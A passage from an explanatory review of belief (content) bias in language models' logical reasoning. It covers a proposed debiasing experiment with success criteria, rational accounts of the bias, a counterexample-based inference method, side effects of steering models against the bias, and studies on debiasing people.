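The researchers would train the models on 48 of the 64 types of premise pair and keep the other 16 for testing, along with new nouns and wordings. The held-out arguments should be hard enough for the models to get about 15% wrong. With 1,000 arguments in each cell, the margin of error would then be about 0.1 for the difference in criterion and about 0.2 for the difference in sensitivity. The researchers would also test the models on free generation, the Wason task, propositional logic and probability. Before and after training, they would measure the plausibility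 and validity directions inside each model and check that it can still identify which conclusions are true.

The relearning test needs a comparison model that never had the bias, and none exists for a large pretrained model. Researchers could run the test with small models instead, pretraining one on ordinary text and another on text in which plausibility doesn't predict validity. They would debias the first, then train both on the same ordinary text and compare how quickly the bias appears in each. Searches on this topic found no study that has made this comparison for content bias.

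Before any training, the researchers would publish what they will count as success and failure. The limits below are one possible choice.

| Measure | Evidence for removal | Evidence against removal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in criterion on held-out forms | The whole 95% interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 | The whole interval lies outside those limits |
| Difference in sensitivity | The whole interval lies between −0.4 and 0.4 | The whole interval lies outside those limits |
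| Swapping plausible nouns for implausible ones | Answers change no more often than when other plausible nouns replace the originals | Answers change more often, mostly in the direction of belief |
| Other tasks | The bias falls there too | The bias stays the same on tasks that the model can do |
| Steering along plausibility | Judgements of truth change but judgements of validity don't | Judgements of validity change as much as before training |
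| Further training on ordinary text | The bias appears no faster than in the model that never had it | The bias appears much faster |

The researchers should require the whole interval to fall within the limits, because a difference that is not significant may only reflect too few arguments or seeds. If the interval crosses one of the limits, the result would be inconclusive and the researchers would need a larger test.

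Suppose the pseudo-word models did well on short arguments but showed a clear difference in criterion on long ones, and steering along plausibility still changed their judgements of validity. The bias would then be overridden, because training would have strengthened the form cue and left the influence of plausibility in place. If the counterfactual models passed both tests and the real-word models failed them, the likely reason would be the balance between belief and validity in the training data, since both had the same practice in logic.

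## What would be lost if content stopped mattering?

A model without content bias ignores plausibility when it judges whether an argument is valid. In most other reasoning, ignoring plausibility would be a mistake, because people rarely state all their premises. "Maria is a surgeon, so she went to medical school" is invalid by form, since it has no premise connecting surgeons with medical school. Anyone who knows how surgeons train supplies the missing premise and accepts the conclusion. A model that looked only at form would reject this and many other everyday arguments.

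Beliefs about a conclusion can also reveal a mistake in an argument. A well-known algebra trick seems to prove that 1 = 2, and readers know it contains an error before they find the hidden division by zero. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so someone who is sure that the premises are true and the conclusion is false can be sure that a step doesn't follow.

### Rational accounts of the bias

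In the earlier worked example, 90% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones have plausible conclusions. Suppose the weak form cue is correct 75% of the time. A judge who uses only form is then right 75% of the time, while one who combines form with plausibility by Bayes' rule is right 77.5% of the time. The second judge does better on invalid arguments (87.5%) but worse on valid ones (67.5%), and rejects every valid argument with an implausible conclusion. With the strong form cue, plausibility never changes the answer, so ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy.

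Lampinen and colleagues point to a similar idea from psychology, that biases are a sensible adaptation to limited time and memory. They cite Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2020) for the view that content effects help people reason quickly and effectively on the tasks they meet most often.

Reasoners can save effort by checking the logic only when a conclusion looks wrong. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss this explanation of belief bias, called "selective scrutiny", in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It predicts that logic will matter more for unbelievable conclusions, as it did for people and most of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested. A shift in threshold can produce the same pattern, however. The habit has some justification, because a believable conclusion is often true even when the argument for it is bad.

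According to other accounts, people reason well but about a different problem from the one the experimenter set. Lampinen and colleagues cite Tessler, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2022), who apply pragmatics, the study of how people interpret what others say, to syllogisms. In conversation, "some of the guests are vegetarians" suggests that some are not, because a speaker who knew that all of them were would normally say so. In logic, the sentence is still true if all of them are. A listener who concludes that some guests eat meat has made a logical error but understood what the speaker meant.

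Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater made a well-known argument of this kind about the Wason task in 1994. They proposed that people choose the cards that should tell them most about whether a rule holds in general, not just on the four cards in front of them. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can favour the "wrong" card. Suppose that in a large pack, 10% of cards have a D on one side and 20% have a 3 on the other. The player thinks it equally likely that every D has a 3 behind it or that letters and numbers are unrelated. The expected information from turning over a card is

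gain = H(½) − Σ P(result) × H(P(rule | result))

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. If the rule holds, half of the 3s have a D behind them. If it doesn't, only a tenth do. Turning over the 3 therefore gains 0.15 bits on average. The 7 gains only 0.05, because even if the rule is false, there is just a 10% chance of finding a D there. So choosing the 3 is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the whole pack.

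### Setting belief aside on request

These accounts explain why people might have a content bias, but they don't make belief-biased answers correct. Someone who asks whether an argument is valid usually wants to know whether it supports its conclusion. If a model answers "valid" because the conclusion is plausible, its answer adds no support, and a user who becomes more confident as a result is counting the same evidence twice. Some reasoning also requires following premises one rejects. A proof by contradiction derives an absurd conclusion from a false assumption, so a model that rejected the derivation because of the absurdity would be rejecting a valid proof.

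Training should therefore teach models when to use content, rather than to ignore it entirely. A model should consider plausibility when a user asks what to believe, but not when the user asks what follows from a set of premises. Language models can already do this to some extent. Lampinen and colleagues report that on the inference task, Chinchilla went from highly biased to nearly perfect answers after seeing a few solved examples, and that even a simple instruction could substantially reduce bias. But prompting is unreliable. In the attestation-bias experiments, telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped.

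Psychologists study the same control in people by asking for both kinds of judgement. Participants in the five experiments of *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* judged conclusions by either validity or believability. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025) used this design in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* with 202 students, who saw two premises and then a conclusion with the cue "Logic" or "Belief".

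The students could not fully separate logic from belief. Under the "Logic" cue, they still accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones. Under the "Belief" cue, they accepted believable conclusions 81 percentage points more often, but the form of the argument also shifted their answers by 48 points.

Some of the arguments were invalid but looked valid, such as "If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared". Before any training, their form affected judgements of belief about as much as a valid form did. Ghasemi and colleagues concluded that people were mostly checking whether the parts of the conclusion matched the parts of the premises, rather than whether the conclusion followed logically.

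Researchers could give a debiased language model the same pair of questions. If the training worked, plausibility should no longer affect its answers about validity but should affect its answers about belief as much as before.

### Using belief to test an inference

The attestation bias described earlier, a model's preference for true statements, can even help it judge inferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) exploit this bias in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. The bias can cause errors on inferences such as "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay." The hypothesis follows, but a model may reject it because lions don't normally eat hay.

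The method replaces the nouns or names so that the premise becomes true. The model first labels the type of each thing mentioned, because a verb's meaning can depend on those types. For example, "kills" implies "cures" when a medicine kills a disease, but not when a person kills an animal. The model then generates true premises, typically ten, with the same verb and types of thing, such as that horses are fed on hay. It estimates the probability that each premise's corresponding hypothesis follows, and the method averages these probabilities. If the inference is sound, every true premise comes with a true hypothesis, so the bias pushes the model towards the right answer.

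Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,784 inferences, which they divided by whether the model's judgment of the hypothesis as true or false pointed to the right answer. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than it would by answering "entails" every time.

| Model and method | All items | Belief helps | Belief misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original question | 23.85 | 82.04 | 0.00 |
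| GPT-3.5, true alternatives | 35.52 | 56.14 | 9.97 |
| Llama-3-70B, original question | 36.66 | 81.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-70B, true alternatives | 50.89 | 69.59 | 23.83 |

Both models improved overall but did worse where belief had helped. For GPT-3.5, this decline accounted for 26 of the 36 points by which the gap between the last two columns shrank. For Llama, it accounted for 11 of 35 points. The method also made the models rely more on word frequency, because they tended to choose well-known names for the new premises.

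True examples can show what is usually true when a premise is true, but not what must be true. Most presidents were born in the country they lead, so a model trained on such examples might wrongly infer that being president of a country entails being born there.

For syllogisms, a similar method can give a definite answer, because one example with true premises and a false conclusion proves a form invalid. The earlier argument that all birds have wings and all swallows have wings, so all swallows are birds, has a believable conclusion. Replacing "swallows" with "bats" leaves both premises true and makes the conclusion false. A model can find this counterexample only if it knows that bats aren't birds, so training that damaged its knowledge of animals could also make it worse at logic.

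### Side effects and overcorrection

Valentino and colleagues tested whether steering against content bias harms other abilities. One of their tests was Rulebreakers, a set of problems where formal logic conflicts with factual knowledge and the model should detect the conflict. An example would be "Anna is in Paris or in France. She is not in France. So she is in Paris." The form is valid, but someone who knows that Paris is in France would not draw the conclusion.

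They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The table shows each measure before and after steering.

| Model | Content effect | Rulebreakers accuracy | Perplexity, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.04, 6.35 | 40.2%, 38.6% | 24.29, 24.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.46, 1.92 | 92.0%, 85.6% | 18.95, 20.58 |
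| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.39, 0.96 | 88.2%, 88.2% | 14.59, 15.17 |

Steering removed Qwen's small content effect without making it worse on Rulebreakers, so models don't have to lose common sense. Gemma's error rate on Rulebreakers rose from 8.0% to 14.4%. Its perplexity rose by about 9% in English and German and 12% in Chinese, and its accuracy on the syllogisms fell slightly. Valentino and colleagues describe the side effects on language modelling as minimal, which fits the other two models better than Gemma. Because steering also made Gemma worse at multi-step deductions, it may have harmed the model's reasoning in general, not just its use of facts.

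A developer could avoid most of these losses by steering the model only when a user asks about validity. Fine-tuning affects every request, unless the developer keeps the changes in separate weights, as LoRA allows, and loads them only when needed. Being able to turn the changes off matters most after training on false facts, which can weaken a model's general ability to tell true statements from false ones.

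Debiasing could also overcorrect. Suppose a developer adds so many counterexamples that only 30% of the valid training arguments have plausible conclusions, compared with 70% of the invalid ones. In the simple Bayesian example, a plausible conclusion then lowers the log-odds of "valid" by 0.85, and an implausible one raises them by the same amount. With a weak form cue, the model gives a valid argument an 88% probability of validity if its conclusion is implausible, but only 56% if it is plausible. Such a model might classify an invalid argument for a conspiracy theory as valid because the theory is absurd.

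Searches found no clear case of overcorrection in a language model. The closest is the LLaMA model fine-tuned on pseudo-words, which did better on unbelievable arguments than on believable ones, possibly by chance. Overcorrection would make CE negative, but SemEval's total content effect would not reveal it because that measure does not show the direction of the bias.

### Debiasing people

Psychologists have tried to reduce belief bias in people for decades, at first mostly by explaining the task better. Evans, Newstead and colleagues reported three such experiments in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). In the first two, they stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises, but belief bias persisted. An earlier study had found that similar instructions helped. In the third experiment, they gave more elaborate instructions that didn't specifically mention necessity, and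 these significantly reduced the bias. They concluded from the combined results that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

The wording may matter because people misunderstand what the experimenter wants. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias often failed or did not replicate. They subtly changed the instructions to clarify the task, and accuracy rose substantially. This supports the pragmatic accounts, since clearer instructions shouldn't help much if people can't judge an argument by its form.

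Measured belief bias also depends on how people answer. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, participants learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable averages, and then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they had to justify their judgements in writing but remained when they used a rating scale. A researcher who had collected only the written answers would have thought the training had removed the bias.

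Training might change a person's first intuition or only help the person correct it afterwards. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues tested this in *Debiasing System 1* (2022) by asking participants for two answers, the first under time pressure while doing a memory task and the second after time to think. After a short explanation of the logic, most participants got even the first answer right, and the improvement lasted at least two months.

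Some of the problems tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is, and none were syllogisms. *Adieu Bias*, a later study with French speakers, gives the example of a person drawn at random from 995 Americans and 5 French people. The person loves wine, often goes on strike and has a month of paid holiday. Most people think this person is French, but the description would have to be 199 times as common among the French as among Americans to make the two equally likely. Training improved first answers in this study as well. In *Boosting debiasing*, which used three types of problem and 120 adults, repeating the training brought further gains that also lasted two months.

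These problems require people to give a stereotype less weight, whereas judging validity requires them to ignore belief entirely. The same training may therefore work less well on syllogisms. For language models, the closest equivalent of a first intuition is a direct answer without written reasoning, so a similar test would compare direct answers before and after training.

Ghasemi and colleagues also trained their students, using diagrams to explain why two forms of argument are valid and two others are not. Before training, under the "Logic" cue, the students accepted invalid arguments that looked valid 81 points more often than invalid arguments that did not. After training, the difference was 50 points. Under the "Belief" cue, it fell only from 46 to 37 points, which could be due to chance. The training had mainly changed how the students answered the question about logic, which is what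 a developer would want from training a model. But on a short test right after the lesson, the students correctly judged only 54% and 52% of arguments in the two invalid forms, so they had not learned the logic well.
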